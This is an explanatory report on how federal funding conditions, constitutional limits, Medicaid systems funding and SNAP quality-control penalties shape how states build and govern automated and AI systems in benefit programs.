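# Federal funding conditions and the governance of AI in state benefit programs

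## Who pays, who runs the programs, and what Washington can require

Federal funding conditions are requirements that American states accept in return for federal money. Three large benefit programs operate under them: unemployment insurance, Medicaid (health coverage for people with low incomes) and the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps). The federal government pays most of the cost of running unemployment insurance and most of the benefits in Medicaid and SNAP. States run all three programs on computer systems that state agencies choose and operate. Those systems now read forms, check claims and flag suspected fraud, and some use artificial intelligence to do so. The federal government does not own these systems and influences them mainly through its funding.

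Suppose a woman in New Mexico who once received SNAP applies again. The state's eligibility system already holds her record, so a software robot registers the application without any help from an employee. If she gets benefits, another robot processes her periodic reports when nothing has changed, and creates a task for a caseworker when something has changed or she has left a line blank. If she moves, a chatbot takes her new address and a third robot enters it in her file. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo to state agencies from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, the federal office that oversees the program, describes all these tools. The state counts such software as a cost of running SNAP, and the federal government reimburses part of that cost. Federal law also requires merit staff, state employees hired under civil-service rules, to decide whether she qualifies. But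 if a robot misreads her form, the error occurs on a state system and she appeals to the state.

### Where the money comes from

Unemployment insurance is the most state-run of the three. Employers pay a state payroll tax, which the state deposits in its own account at the U.S. Treasury and uses to pay regular benefits. The federal government's leverage comes from a second tax, which is 6 percent of the first $7,000 of each worker's yearly wages, or $420. Employers who pay into a state fund under a law approved by the Secretary of Labor can take a credit of up to 5.4 points, which can reduce the tax to $42. If a state's law lost approval, its employers would owe ten times as much federal tax for each worker, in addition to any state tax.

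The Department of Labor pays for administration, including staff and computers, through grants that depend on what Congress appropriates. The gap between authorized and appropriated funds dates from the program's early years. In *Steward Machine Co. v. Davis* (1937), the decision that upheld the scheme, Justice Cardozo recorded that Congress had authorized $49 million in grants for the second year and appropriated $29 million. To receive a grant, a state must use administrative methods that the Secretary finds likely to ensure "full payment of unemployment compensation when due". In 1971 the Supreme Court read "when due" to mean the earliest point at which payment is administratively feasible after both worker and employer have had a chance to be heard. A fraud filter that freezes claims for weeks therefore conflicts with a federal duty, even though Congress wrote that duty in the 1930s with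 clerks and paper files in mind.

In Medicaid both governments pay for care, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, oversees the states. The matching rate, the share of a state's spending that the federal government pays, follows a formula:

federal share = 1 − 0.45 × (state income per person ÷ national income per person)²

By law, the federal government pays between 50 and 83 percent of a state's Medicaid benefit costs. A state with average per capita income gets 55 percent, and a state with income a fifth below the average gets about 71 percent. The federal share is 90 percent for adults who qualify through the 2010 expansion. The federal government also pays 50 percent of most administrative costs, and considerably more for building and running computer systems if federal officials approve the plans first.

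For decades the federal government paid the full cost of SNAP benefits and about half the cost of administration, through the Food and Nutrition Service in the Department of Agriculture. A state that overpaid a household therefore lost nothing, so Congress attached penalties to the payment error rate, the share of benefit dollars that states pay wrongly, with overpayments and underpayments added together. Reviewers estimate the rate each year from a sample of cases, a process called quality control. The 2025 budget law, Public Law 119-21, cuts the federal share of administrative costs to a quarter starting in October 2026 and makes states with high error rates pay part of the cost of benefits starting in October 2027.

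### The levers

Federal officials and Congress have ten main ways of turning this money into influence over a state's systems. In order of legal force, strongest first, they are:

- Statute: Congress writes the condition into law, and a state that takes the money takes the duty with it.
- Regulation: an agency spells out the statute, normally after inviting public comment, and the result binds states as law.
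- Withholding: the agency refuses or delays federal money until the state meets a condition.
- Disallowance: the agency demands back money that the state has already claimed.
- Error penalty: a state whose payment error rate runs too high owes the federal government money.
- Prior approval: federal officials must approve a state's plan for a computer system before federal money pays for it.
- Matching rate: Congress pays a larger share of the costs it wants states to take on.
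- Audit finding: an auditor, often in the single audit (the yearly audit of a state's federal spending), reports a failure that the state must answer.
- Program letter: an agency tells states in writing what a program requires, usually without the force of law.
- One-off grant: an agency offers money for a particular project, and a state can turn it down.

The legal rank of a federal lever is a poor guide to its effect. A generous matching rate can move most states within a few years, while a clear statute may go unenforced for decades. Judging any one use of a lever means asking whether states complied; whether the technology got better for the people whose cases it handled; whether states responded in ways nobody wanted, such as turning away complicated applicants to bring an error rate down; and whether federal agencies could check what states had done and act on it. A state can send in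 every form that Washington asks for and still run software that loses people's documents, and a federal office that reads only the forms would wrongly count that as a success.

### What the Constitution allows

Congress's power to set conditions comes from the Spending Clause in Article I, which lets it tax and spend for "the general Welfare". Congress cannot order a state legislature to insure the unemployed, but it can make refusal expensive. Four Supreme Court decisions define how much financial pressure it may apply, including one that arose from unemployment insurance and one from Medicaid.

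In *Steward Machine*, an Alabama company sued to recover $46.14 in federal unemployment tax, arguing among other things that the 90 percent credit coerced the states. Only Wisconsin had an unemployment insurance law before 1935, and forty-two more states had passed one by the time of the ruling in 1937, which gave the argument some support. Cardozo replied that many states had wanted such laws but feared that if they acted alone, the tax would handicap their employers against competitors in neighboring states. A credit open to every state removed that fear. Alabama could repeal its law at any time and lose only the credit. He put the limit at "the point at which pressure turns into compulsion" but declined to say where that point lay. He also defended the conditions on the credit, because without them a state might collect it for a law that protected nobody and was an unemployment law "in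 name and nothing more". The same reasoning supports a condition on software, because a bad computer system can undermine a benefit just as a bad statute can.

Cardozo insisted that the conditions were terms of a statute and not of a contract. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court took nearly the opposite view. The case concerned a grant program for people with developmental disabilities, under which Pennsylvania had received about $1.6 million in 1976. One section of the law declared that they had a right to treatment in the least restrictive setting, and a federal appeals court had required states to provide it at their own expense. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that spending laws are "much in the nature of a contract" and that a state cannot knowingly accept a term it is unaware of. If Congress wants to impose a condition, it must do so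 "unambiguously". Other sections of the same law used the words "as a condition", but the section on treatment did not, so the justices read it as stating a preference.

Of the limits on funding conditions, clear notice is the most likely to cause problems for a federal rule on AI, because Congress wrote the core duties of all three programs long before benefit offices used machine learning. But Congress sometimes authorizes an agency to add its own conditions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* explains, and a regulation within that authority can supply the detail. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, a critique of an attempt to attach AI conditions to broadband grants, writes that a state must be able to find the condition in the statute or in rules that the statute clearly authorizes. How strictly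 courts will apply the notice requirement is less settled. Listwa and Flaherty (2025), in *Contract Law for the Spending Clause*, regard its recent development in the lower courts as problematic, though they are writing about private suits for damages, where a state or school may owe money for breaking a condition it did not foresee.

The Supreme Court's *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) gathered the limits into one test. South Dakota let nineteen-year-olds buy beer of up to 3.2 percent alcohol. In 1984 Congress had directed the Secretary of Transportation to withhold a percentage of highway money from any state with a drinking age below 21. Chief Justice William Rehnquist took the requirements in turn:

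1. The spending must serve the general welfare, a question on which courts defer substantially to Congress. Congress had found that uneven drinking ages gave young people a reason to drink and drive.
2. The condition must be unambiguous. This one could hardly have been plainer.
3. The condition should relate to the federal interest in the program. Safe interstate travel is one of the main purposes of highway money.
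4. The condition must not induce a state to do something unconstitutional. Raising the drinking age would violate nobody's rights.
5. The inducement must not amount to compulsion.

The parties argued mostly about the Twenty-first Amendment, which gives states wide control over the sale of alcohol, but John Dinan, in his introduction to Teaching American History's *South Dakota v. Dole*, calls the fifth requirement the key point of contention. The state stood to lose 5 percent of its funding under certain highway programs, and Rehnquist found the charge of coercion "more rhetoric than fact". He also rejected the argument that a condition is coercive, and so invalid, because nearly every state obeys it.

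The limit on pressure remained theoretical for seventy-five years after *Steward Machine*, until the Supreme Court applied it in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required states to extend Medicaid by 2014 to adults with incomes up to 133 percent of the poverty level, and a state that refused risked losing its existing Medicaid money as well as the new money. Chief Justice John Roberts gave two connected reasons for finding this coercive. The first was that a refusal put more than 10 percent of the average state's budget at risk, since Medicaid took more than 20 percent of that budget and the federal government paid at least half of Medicaid's share. South Dakota had risked less than half of one percent. The second was that Medicaid had covered particular groups, such as poor families with children and disabled people, and the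 expansion looked to Roberts like a new program that states could not have foreseen when they joined the old one. Congress was using the money for the old program to force states into the new one. He called this "economic dragooning". Justices Breyer and Kagan joined him, and four other justices wrote similarly in a joint dissent, as Willamette Law Online's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012) records. States could still accept the expansion, but the government could no longer take existing Medicaid funds from those that refused.

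Roberts did not say whether a threat to 8 percent of a state's budget, or 5, would be lawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) pointed out that few federal programs are nearly as large as Medicaid, so the ruling might change little. In practice, it leaves Washington fairly free to set conditions on technology. Administrative grants for unemployment insurance, or the extra matching money for one Medicaid computer system, are far too small a part of a state budget for the threat of losing them to be coercive. Threatening all of a state's Medicaid money over a new demand about algorithms, which no state agreed to when it joined, would be legally risky.

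### Program letters and their odd authority

Federal agencies give most of their instructions about benefit software in program letters. A regulation is binding because Congress authorized the agency to make it and the agency followed a public procedure. Agencies issue letters without that procedure, so a letter can explain an existing duty but cannot create one. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's automation memo states that guidance documents "lack the force and effect of law" unless a statute expressly authorizes them or a contract incorporates them.

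Yet the same memo repeatedly uses the word "must". Some of its demands have a firm legal basis. A SNAP regulation already requires states to report major changes in how they run the program, and the Service treats robots like New Mexico's as major changes. The demand about AI has a weaker basis. A state that wants to use AI, or any tool unlike those on the Service's list, must first ask for approval and explain how it will limit bias, protect the role of merit staff, support appeals and monitor accuracy. The Service initially links such requests to its power to grant waivers. Later in the memo, it says waivers are necessary for tools that would depart from the regulations or the statute, and it bases the general approval requirement on its own weighing of responsible innovation, civil rights, privacy and risk. A state whose AI tool broke no existing rule could therefore argue that it doesn't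 need to ask for approval.

Few states have much reason to make that argument. The office that wrote the letter also reviews the state's next request for money, and federal reviewers will probably apply its reading of a regulation when they look for costs to disallow. A state that followed the letter also has a good answer to a later complaint. *Agency Enforcement of Spending Clause Statutes* (Pasachoff 2014) describes how state agencies tend to have units that mirror the federal grant programs, partly so that each program pays for its own staff. The people who receive a SNAP letter therefore mostly have jobs funded by SNAP. They tend to follow a letter only while it is in effect, however, and a new administration can withdraw it in a day.

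Agencies routinely issue letters interpreting regulations, but since 2025 courts have also had to deal with officials who threaten to withhold money over demands that appear in no statute or regulation. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026) separates statutory conditions, which include regulations, from executive conditions, which officials impose through their discretion over enforcement and priorities. The *Dole* test was developed for statutory conditions. Some courts have applied it and related tests to executive conditions without comment, and others have refused. The article favors closer scrutiny of executive conditions because officials can aim them at one target, drop them without notice and keep them secret, but it concedes that judges who police them too eagerly could obstruct daily program administration. Vague presidential conditions predate this administration.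 Hills (2026), in *Ending the "Woke" Wars*, draws a parallel to Richard Nixon's affirmative-action mandate for federal contractors. The volume of litigation is unusual, though, and according to *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), the Supreme Court's first response has largely been to steer the disputes away from the district courts and toward the Court of Federal Claims.

### Whether cutting off money is a usable threat

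Every tool on the list gets some of its force from the threat of withholding federal funds, but agencies rarely withhold them. The political scientist V. O. Key observed in 1937 that the power to withhold was formidable but seldom used. In *Spending Clause Litigation in the Roberts Court*, Bagenstos (2008) described the chance of withholding as "remote at best".

Pasachoff describes the long sequence of steps that comes before a funding cut-off. Federal staff first offer technical help and negotiate. They may then sign a compliance agreement, in which the state promises particular changes over a set period. If the state has misspent money, the agency recovers it or disallows the cost. The agency can also classify the state as "high risk" and require quarterly reports instead of yearly ones, or make the state spend its own money first and claim reimbursement afterward. It can then issue a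 cease-and-desist order, refer the case to the Justice Department, or withhold funds, usually with a right to a hearing and then to court review. A state can delay the process at many of these steps.

Pasachoff wants agencies to threaten funding cut-offs more often, and she responds to four objections. The most serious is that cut-offs hurt the people the grant exists to help; the law professor Pamela Karlan called the cut-off a "blunderbuss weapon". Pasachoff answers that an agency can withhold part of a grant, or delay it until the state corrects the violation, and can sometimes send administrative money directly to local offices. Recovering misspent funds also takes money out of a program, and people seldom object to that. Her main argument is that critics measure harm against the wrong baseline, because beneficiaries are already suffering from the violation, and states have no reason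 to end it if they know the agency never withholds money.

The second objection is that cut-offs offend state sovereignty. She replies that holding a state to its agreement respects its sovereignty, and that many violations come from poor administration and have little to do with policy choices. The same is true of most software failures. The third objection is that grant offices exist to give money away and lack the staff to take it back. She replies that some officials do think as enforcers and that private lawsuits face practical obstacles too. The fourth is that governors and members of Congress will block any cut-off, and she replies that political alliances shift. Her best evidence is from the 1960s, when federal officials cut off money to Southern school districts that refused to desegregate, and threatened to do so elsewhere, with considerable effect.

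The replies depend partly on the 2012 Medicaid ruling, which many scholars read as a transfer of power to the states. Pasachoff (2013) suggested that it might, paradoxically, lead to more federal enforcement. Neither side has much hard evidence on how federal officials weigh cutting off funds, as Pasachoff acknowledges in calling for interviews with them. *Pasachoff on Agency Defunding of Federal Grantees*, a response in the Yale Journal on Regulation, made the related complaint that agencies police grants all the time but scholars have produced little theory about it.

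Her case is weaker for these three programs than for grants in general, partly for a reason she gives herself. She accepts that losing a long-standing formula grant probably hurts people more than losing a short-term project grant, because more of them have come to rely on it. Unemployment insurance, Medicaid and SNAP are among the most entrenched grants. The smaller, gentler cut-offs she recommends have another problem. To avoid touching anyone's benefits, an agency has to withhold administrative money, which pays for caseworkers and computers. One of her first examples of a broken grant condition involves states that wrongly ended food stamps for tens of thousands of people and did very little to fix it. Taking administrative funds from such a state would leave it with less to spend on finding those people and repairing the system that dropped them. The threat might still be worth making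 if the state expected the agency to carry it out and fixed the system first, but agencies have given states little reason to expect that.

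## Paying for state computer systems, 1972 to 2026

Agencies seldom carry out threats to cut off money, but since 1972 Medicaid has also offered states extra money for computer systems that meet federal conditions. The federal government pays 90 percent of the cost of designing, building and installing an approved system and 75 percent of the cost of running one, instead of the usual 50 percent for administrative costs.

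Suppose a state builds an eligibility system for $100 million. The state pays $10 million if the federal government covers 90 percent and $50 million if it covers 50 percent. If the system costs $20 million a year to run, the state's share is $5 million a year with federal approval and $10 million without it. Over the build and ten years of operation, the state would pay $60 million with approval and $150 million without it. The higher federal share also gives the state less reason to control costs. If the build runs $20 million over budget and federal officials accept the increase, the state pays only $2 million more.

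### From paying claims to deciding who qualifies

Congress created the 90 percent rate for systems that process bills from doctors and hospitals. The statute, reproduced in *Legal Background and Authority* from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), calls them "mechanized claims processing and information retrieval systems". A 1980 law added standards that a system must meet to qualify for the rate, and Congress revised those standards in 1986.

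In early 2011 the federal government still paid only the ordinary 50 percent of the cost of the software that decides who gets Medicaid. States would soon need a lot of this software, because the Affordable Care Act would bring new income rules and millions of new applicants in 2014. That April, CMS's *Medicaid Program; Federal Funding for Medicaid Eligibility Determination and Enrollment Activities* (2011) opened the higher rates to eligibility systems, with the 90 percent rate for building them set to expire at the end of 2015. It also set standards for timeliness, accuracy, efficiency and integrity. In December 2015 a second rule, CMS's *Medicaid Program; Mechanized Claims Processing and Information Retrieval Systems (90/10)*, removed the time limit. The higher rates have been available for eligibility systems ever since, but on a weaker legal footing than for claims systems, whose rate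 Congress wrote into the statute. CMS extended that rate to eligibility systems by regulation and could try to withdraw it the same way.

### How a state gets the money

States must get prior approval to receive the higher rate. According to HHS (2010), the process is meant to limit financial risk, avoid incompatible systems and make sure that a system supports the program and works as the law intends. The main steps are in part 95 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the conditions specific to Medicaid are in part 433 of title 42.

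1. The state can first ask for money just to study its needs. The planning document usually runs to six to ten pages and contains a budget, a schedule and a promise to analyze the alternatives. HHS recommends this step for large projects but does not require it.
2. The state writes an implementation plan, with a feasibility study, a cost-benefit analysis, a staffing statement, a schedule, a budget, a division of costs among programs, and arrangements for security and disaster recovery.
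3. CMS reviews the plan, and the state must have approval before it spends any money that it wants to claim at 90 percent. If HHS has not responded within 60 days of acknowledging a request, the state has provisional approval.
4. The state submits its request for bids, and later the contract, if the contract will exceed $500,000. It can instead certify on a standard checklist that these documents follow the rules.
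5. While the contractor builds and tests the system, the state reports every year. It must report sooner if the projected cost rises by $300,000 or 10 percent, whichever is less, or if a major milestone slips by more than 60 days. HHS can require an independent reviewer for a risky project.
6. The state tells CMS in writing that the finished system meets the conditions, and CMS decides whether to approve it, a decision known as certification. The 75 percent rate applies from the start of the quarter after the system met the conditions.
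7. CMS reviews the running system periodically. If parts of it fail, CMS can cut the rate for those parts to 50 percent. The state can appeal, but the cut takes effect in the meantime.

Much of this is routine correspondence about purchases. In a letter published by the New Hampshire Secretary of State (2019), federal officials agreed to pay 90 percent of the cost of a Salesforce software framework. The letter also addressed a request for 150 tablets that would let caseworkers use the eligibility system in interview rooms and lobbies. The officials had asked the state for more information once. Their approval covered spending through September 2019.

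SNAP covers a smaller share of system costs and requires more testing. Under *State Systems Advance Planning Document (APD) process* (7 CFR 277.18), a state needs federal approval for projects of $6 million or more. In July 2026, shortly before the cut under the 2025 budget law took effect, the regulation still set the federal share at 50 percent. The state must give the Food and Nutrition Service a complete test plan and test every aspect of eligibility. Agency staff run scripted cases through the system, and the Service sees the results before it lets the state start a pilot. The pilot handles the full caseload of one area, usually for at least three months, and the state needs a second federal approval before it uses the system statewide. The Service can withhold further funding at either point.

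Congress asked for this in the 2008 farm bill, and the Food and Nutrition Service put it into effect in 2014 through *Automated Data Processing and Information Retrieval System Requirements*. States must also plan to test how a system affects eligible households' access to benefits and the accuracy of payments. Medicaid's funding rules include a similar but narrower requirement that a state show, through performance testing, that an eligibility system can apply the 2010 act's income rules.

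### What the conditions cover

CMS approves a Medicaid system only if it meets the 22 conditions in section 433.112 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Some protect the government's investment. The state must own any software built with the 90 percent federal funding, and HHS gets a free license to use and share it. The state must name its key staff on each project and say how it will respond if a major milestone fails. It must also document the system well enough for a different contractor to run it.

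Others concern the technology itself:

- States must build in modules with open interfaces, so that they can replace one part without replacing the rest.
- They must keep the business rules (the program's eligibility and payment policies) separate from the core code, in a form that both people and machines can read.
- They must promote the sharing and reuse of Medicaid technology. Some did this long before the rule; Wisconsin's eligibility system, in statewide use since 1994, began as a transfer from Florida.
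- The system must support accurate and timely decisions and effective communication with beneficiaries.
- It must produce data and performance reports that help officials evaluate the program.

No funding condition mentions artificial intelligence, testing for bias or explaining a decision to the person it affects. The closest to a bias rule is a general duty to comply with federal civil rights laws and accessibility standards, which a state can accept without measuring how its software treats different groups. The funding rules require one kind of notice to patients, but it lists the services Medicaid paid for, with dates and amounts, and does not explain why anyone lost coverage.

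The condition on business rules comes closest to regulating automated decisions. If an agency has written down that a household above a certain income is ineligible, a lawyer can check that rule without reading the program. A model that learned from past cases contains no list of rules to check. CMS could plausibly refuse the higher rate to a system that used such a model to decide eligibility, although the condition was written for conventional software and doesn't address models that learn from data.

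A funding condition also does little if nobody checks the system's output. The funding rules have required effective communication with beneficiaries since 2011, yet Colorado's auditors repeatedly found widespread problems in notices from the state's eligibility system, including wrong dates and contradictory information (Blodnieks 2026, *Medicaid Eligibility System Vendor Map*).

### Who builds the systems

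Federal and state spending on Medicaid systems reached $9.0 billion in fiscal 2025, and contractors received 82 percent of it, according to figures from the Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission (MACPAC), which advises Congress. The figures, reported in EconoTimes' *Senate Democrats Seek Medicaid IT Penalties Ahead of 2027 Work Rule* (2026), cover claims processing and other functions as well as eligibility.

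Only a handful of states run their own eligibility systems, according to *Democrats Demand Tougher Standards for Companies Running Medicaid Systems* (Liss and Pradhan 2026). The consulting firm Deloitte dominates the rest of the market. Route Fifty's *Florida's Deloitte-run computer system cut off new moms entitled to Medicaid* (2024) includes a KFF Health News analysis that found 25 states had awarded Deloitte eligibility contracts worth at least $6 billion. MACPAC says competition is limited because interconnected systems are expensive to change and states often require bidders to have worked on Medicaid before.

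Georgia's contract with Deloitte, signed in 2014, was worth $528 million by January 2023. A year later, state officials wrote that the system "lacks flexibility and adaptability", according to an assessment that KFF Health News obtained. Modular design was supposed to provide both qualities. Requiring that another contractor be able to operate a system doesn't make switching cheap, and a state that has spent years on one vendor's system has good reason to keep it.

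KFF Health News found that contracts cap the number of hours or updates each year, so states must choose which faults to fix first. Federal matching rates also favor new features over repairs. HHS defines an enhancement as a change that takes software beyond its original purposes, and it counts the correction of minor errors as maintenance. A state therefore pays 10 cents of each dollar for a new feature and 25 cents for correcting a minor error. Deloitte has responded to complaints about errors by saying that states own the technology, direct how it operates and make the policy decisions. This is true, so a beneficiary who loses coverage through a fault has to deal with a state agency that may depend on Deloitte to correct it.

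The 2025 budget law has sent more work to the same companies. States must apply a work requirement to many adults on Medicaid by January 1, 2027, a deadline that CMS (2026) confirmed in its interim final rule. In Iowa, Accenture estimated in March 2025 that checking work status for the state's own planned requirement would cost up to $7 million. By July, its estimate was about $20.3 million for the federal requirement and other Medicaid changes, according to KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*. Estimates in five states totaled at least $45.6 million.

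CMS responded by bargaining with vendors. Ten pledged discounts and free services that CMS valued at $600 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *10 Medicaid vendors pledge $600M in discounted, free services*. States had expected to pay $3 million to $10 million each, but it is unclear how much any particular state saved. Vermont could not use the discounted module offered by its vendor, Optum, because it would have had to move to a new system. As the main payer, CMS had some influence over prices, which it used to obtain voluntary pledges rather than acting through its existing contract reviews.

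In October 2025, three Democratic senators wrote to Deloitte about eligible people losing coverage through system errors (Senate Finance Committee, 2025), and they also questioned other contractors. In an interim report a year later, they said that none of the five companies they examined had supplied the contracts the senators had requested. They recommended public contracts, regular reports on errors, independent audits, and financial penalties when a system failure wrongly ends someone's coverage. HHS could do much of this without relying on the companies' goodwill, because its regulations already require states to give it access to every aspect of a system, including contractors' cost records.

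### Unemployment insurance, where no standing match exists

An unemployment agency that wants a new system has no such formula. It must use its yearly administrative grant, state funds or whatever money Congress votes after a crisis. The results were visible when claims surged in 2020. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, studied eight states in its report *Unemployment Insurance* (2023). Six were still replacing systems between 7 and about 50 years old. The other two had finished in 2018 and 2021. All eight relied extensively on contractors, and most reported lacking the staff and expertise to manage the work. GAO chose the states for variety, so the findings don't describe the whole country.

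Wyoming, Colorado, Arizona and North Dakota formed a consortium, WyCAN, to share the expense of building one benefit system, but it broke up in the 2010s without delivering the system.

In 2021 Congress provided $2 billion to improve unemployment insurance, and the Department of Labor set up an office to spend it. FedScoop's *Labor Department sets out new vision for IT modernization* describes officials' plans for open, modular software that states could reuse and improve in stages. Officials also planned an AI prototyping project with Stanford University and a joint project with New Jersey on how people file claims. The department expected to tell states to test facial recognition for bias and to offer another way to prove identity. As written, these plans went further than Medicaid's 22 conditions, but their effect depended on guidance and on money that could run out.

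Congress later cut the appropriation in half. Nextgov/FCW's *Labor cancels unemployment modernization grants for states* (2025) reports that the Department of Labor ended the grants in May 2025, saying they no longer matched its priorities. By then it had awarded more than $780 million, and states had completed over 225 projects, including New Jersey's first new application form in more than a decade. States had expected to have the money until the end of 2028. Michele Evermore, a former official in the modernization office, estimated that as much as $400 million was unspent. The department told states to return what they had left, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Rescission of American Rescue Plan Act Grants is a Major Setback*.

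Evermore blamed "a government-wide CTRL+F sweep for the word 'equity'". A department spokesperson said the previous administration had squandered the money on wasteful projects. Some evidence supports the complaint about results. The Labor Department's inspector general reviewed $219 million in grants meant to widen access in 45 states and the District of Columbia. *ETA Did Not Ensure ARPA Grants Demonstrated Improvements in Access* (2025), the resulting report, was issued three months after the cancellation and concluded that the department had not made sure the grants showed improvements. The finding concerns federal oversight of one part of the money. It provides little evidence about the fraud controls that other grants paid for, and none about whether unfinished systems would have worked.

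GAO found in 2023 that the Department of Labor had never measured how well states' unemployment technology performed. In December 2024 the department published optional standards for states, with measures such as processing errors and how long a person takes to complete a task. In April 2026 department officials told GAO that they were reassessing the approach to fit the administration's priorities.

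### Could the match carry rules for AI?

Medicaid's federal match for state computer systems has clear advantages as a way to set requirements for AI. The sums are large, but too small a share of a state's budget to raise the coercion problem the Supreme Court identified in 2012. Federal officials see a project before the state signs the contract, when changes cost less. If a state refuses them access to a system, CMS must stop paying for it.

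To add conditions, CMS must propose a change in the Federal Register, answer comments and give states time to adapt. The last of the 22 conditions lets it impose more through formal guidance, but only to carry out existing requirements. CMS could base a duty to test AI tools for accuracy on the existing condition about accurate decisions, but it would need a firmer legal basis for a new right to an explanation.

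The harder problem is that federal reviewers look mostly at budgets, schedules, staffing and feasibility, which make up most of the implementation plan. A state needs new approval mainly when a project's cost, timing or scope changes. A rise in the number of people wrongly cut off from benefits does not require new approval. Reviewers can inspect how a system works after launch, but HHS requires no more than a two-page yearly summary for a Medicaid system that is no longer in development.

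Dollar thresholds are also a poor way to decide which AI purchases need federal approval. In 1996 HHS raised the approval threshold for purchases at the ordinary matching rate from $500,000 to $5 million to reduce states' paperwork. That made sense when consequential systems were also expensive. An agency can now subscribe to a document reader or a chatbot for far less, and a contract under $500,000 is generally exempt from contract review even at Medicaid's higher matching rates. The Food and Nutrition Service's 2025 automation memo instead tied approval to the kind of tool a state wants to use.

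The penalty is also modest. In the example above, cutting the rate from 75 to 50 percent would cost the state $5 million a year if the whole system failed. If CMS cut the rate only for a faulty module that cost $2 million a year to run, the state would lose $500,000 a year. CMS can waive the cut for good cause for up to two quarters, and it can restore up to a year of lost money once the state fixes the problem. The vendor loses money only if its contract with the state provides for it.

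SNAP's testing rules are a better model than Medicaid's for judging decisions. Reviewers can also use the System Integrity Review Tool, a checklist in USDA's *SNAP Document Library* that covers program requirements, system controls and testing. But a three-month pilot measures a system only at launch. If a vendor later retrains a model, the software may approve and reject different people while performing the same function, and the state could class the change as maintenance. The Food and Nutrition Service can order a state to repeat its tests after a significant modification. Medicaid's funding rules give CMS a general power of review but contain no such retesting provision. CMS asked for information about technical standards for Medicaid systems in August 2026 and could use that process to propose one.

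## Penalties for SNAP payment errors, 1977 to 2018

Quality control reviewers check individual SNAP payments every month, whereas a pilot tests a new computer system for a few months. The resulting payment error rate includes mistakes by caseworkers, households and computer programs. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger advocacy group, traces quality control to the Food Stamp Act of 1977 and says its original purpose was diagnosis rather than punishment.

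### How quality control works

1. Each month the state lists the households that received SNAP and picks about a twelfth of its yearly sample, usually by taking every so-many-th name after a random start. Under USDA's *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C* (2023), the sampling regulation, a state with 60,000 or more households must pick at least 2,400 cases a year. The minimum falls to 1,020 if the state promises not to use the size of the sample to challenge its rate.
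2. A state reviewer reads the file, interviews the household, checks its income, rent and other circumstances, and calculates the correct benefit for that month.
3. The reviewer leaves small errors out of the rate. The threshold was $37 in 2014 and rose to $58 for fiscal 2026, according to USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025). The exception is a household that was not eligible at all, whose whole benefit counts as an error whatever its size.
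4. Federal reviewers from the Food and Nutrition Service check about a third of the state's cases again.
5. The Service adjusts the state's figures for what its own reviewers found, using the statistical method of regression, as USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* explains.
6. It adds overpayments to underpayments and divides the sum by total benefits.

In simplified form, the adjustment in step 5 is:

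adjusted error per case = F + b × (S − s)

F is the average error federal reviewers found in the cases they rechecked, and s is the average error state reviewers found in those same cases. S is the state's average across its full sample, and b measures how closely the federal findings follow the state's. Suppose F is $36 per case, s is $33, S is $35 and b is 1. The adjusted error is then $38, about 11 percent of an average benefit of $340. If federal reviewers agree with the state on every case, F equals s, b is 1, and the official rate is the state's own rate. The safeguard therefore depends on federal reviewers being willing and able to disagree with the state.

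The error rate used to set penalties also leaves out people whom a state wrongly turns away. States review a separate sample of denials and terminations, and 44.5 percent of those reviewed for fiscal 2023 had a mistake in the decision or the procedure, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025). The rate does count errors in benefits for households with complicated finances. Households with both earnings and other income received 12 percent of benefits that year and accounted for 22 percent of the dollars in error, so a state that made it harder for them to enroll could expect a lower rate.

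### How precise the rate is

A reviewer who marks each of 1,000 cases as either right or wrong might find 10 percent wrong. The standard error, which measures how much results vary between random samples, is √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.9 points in either direction.

The real rate is usually less precise, because it measures dollars and a few large errors can change it substantially. Georgia completed 1,055 reviews in fiscal 2023 and had an official rate of 12.07 percent with a standard error of 1.03 points, for a 95 percent interval of about 10.1 to 14.1 percent. A larger caseload doesn't make the estimate more precise if the sample stays the same size. California had nearly three million households on SNAP, completed 907 reviews and had a slightly wider margin than Georgia. Bauer and Schanzenbach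 (2026) calculated in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* that the average standard error across the states is about 1.1 points, so a typical interval is more than four points wide.

### The penalty and the bonus

The penalty formula that Congress adopted in 2002 allows for this uncertainty. The text of the statute, 7 U.S.C. 2025(c), appears in USDA's *Appendix A1 Food Nutrition Act Quality Control Provision REVISED FOR AE79*. A state becomes liable only if, for the second year in a row, there is a 95 percent probability that its rate exceeds 105 percent of the national rate. The amount is then:

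liability = benefits issued × (state rate − 6 percent) × 10 percent

A state that issues $2 billion in benefits with an 11 percent error rate owes $2 billion × 5 percent × 10 percent, or $10 million. The Secretary of Agriculture can let the state spend up to half of that on improving its administration, without federal matching money. The Secretary can also designate up to half as "at risk", which the state pays only if it becomes liable again the next year. The state can appeal to an administrative law judge and claim good cause, such as a natural disaster or a strike.

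Because the test compares states with one another, a state with the same error rate can owe $10 million or nothing, depending on the national rate. If the national rate is 8 percent, the threshold is 8.4 percent, and a state at 11 percent with an ordinary margin of error exceeds it by enough to owe a penalty. If the national rate is 10 percent, the threshold is 10.5 percent, and the same state probably owes nothing. In fiscal 2023, 28 states had rates above 10 percent, but only seven were liable, for a total of $102 million. Georgia's rate was twice the 6 percent standard but still below the threshold. Bauer and Schanzenbach point out that the 2025 budget law, which will charge states part of the cost of benefits, makes no allowance for sampling error.

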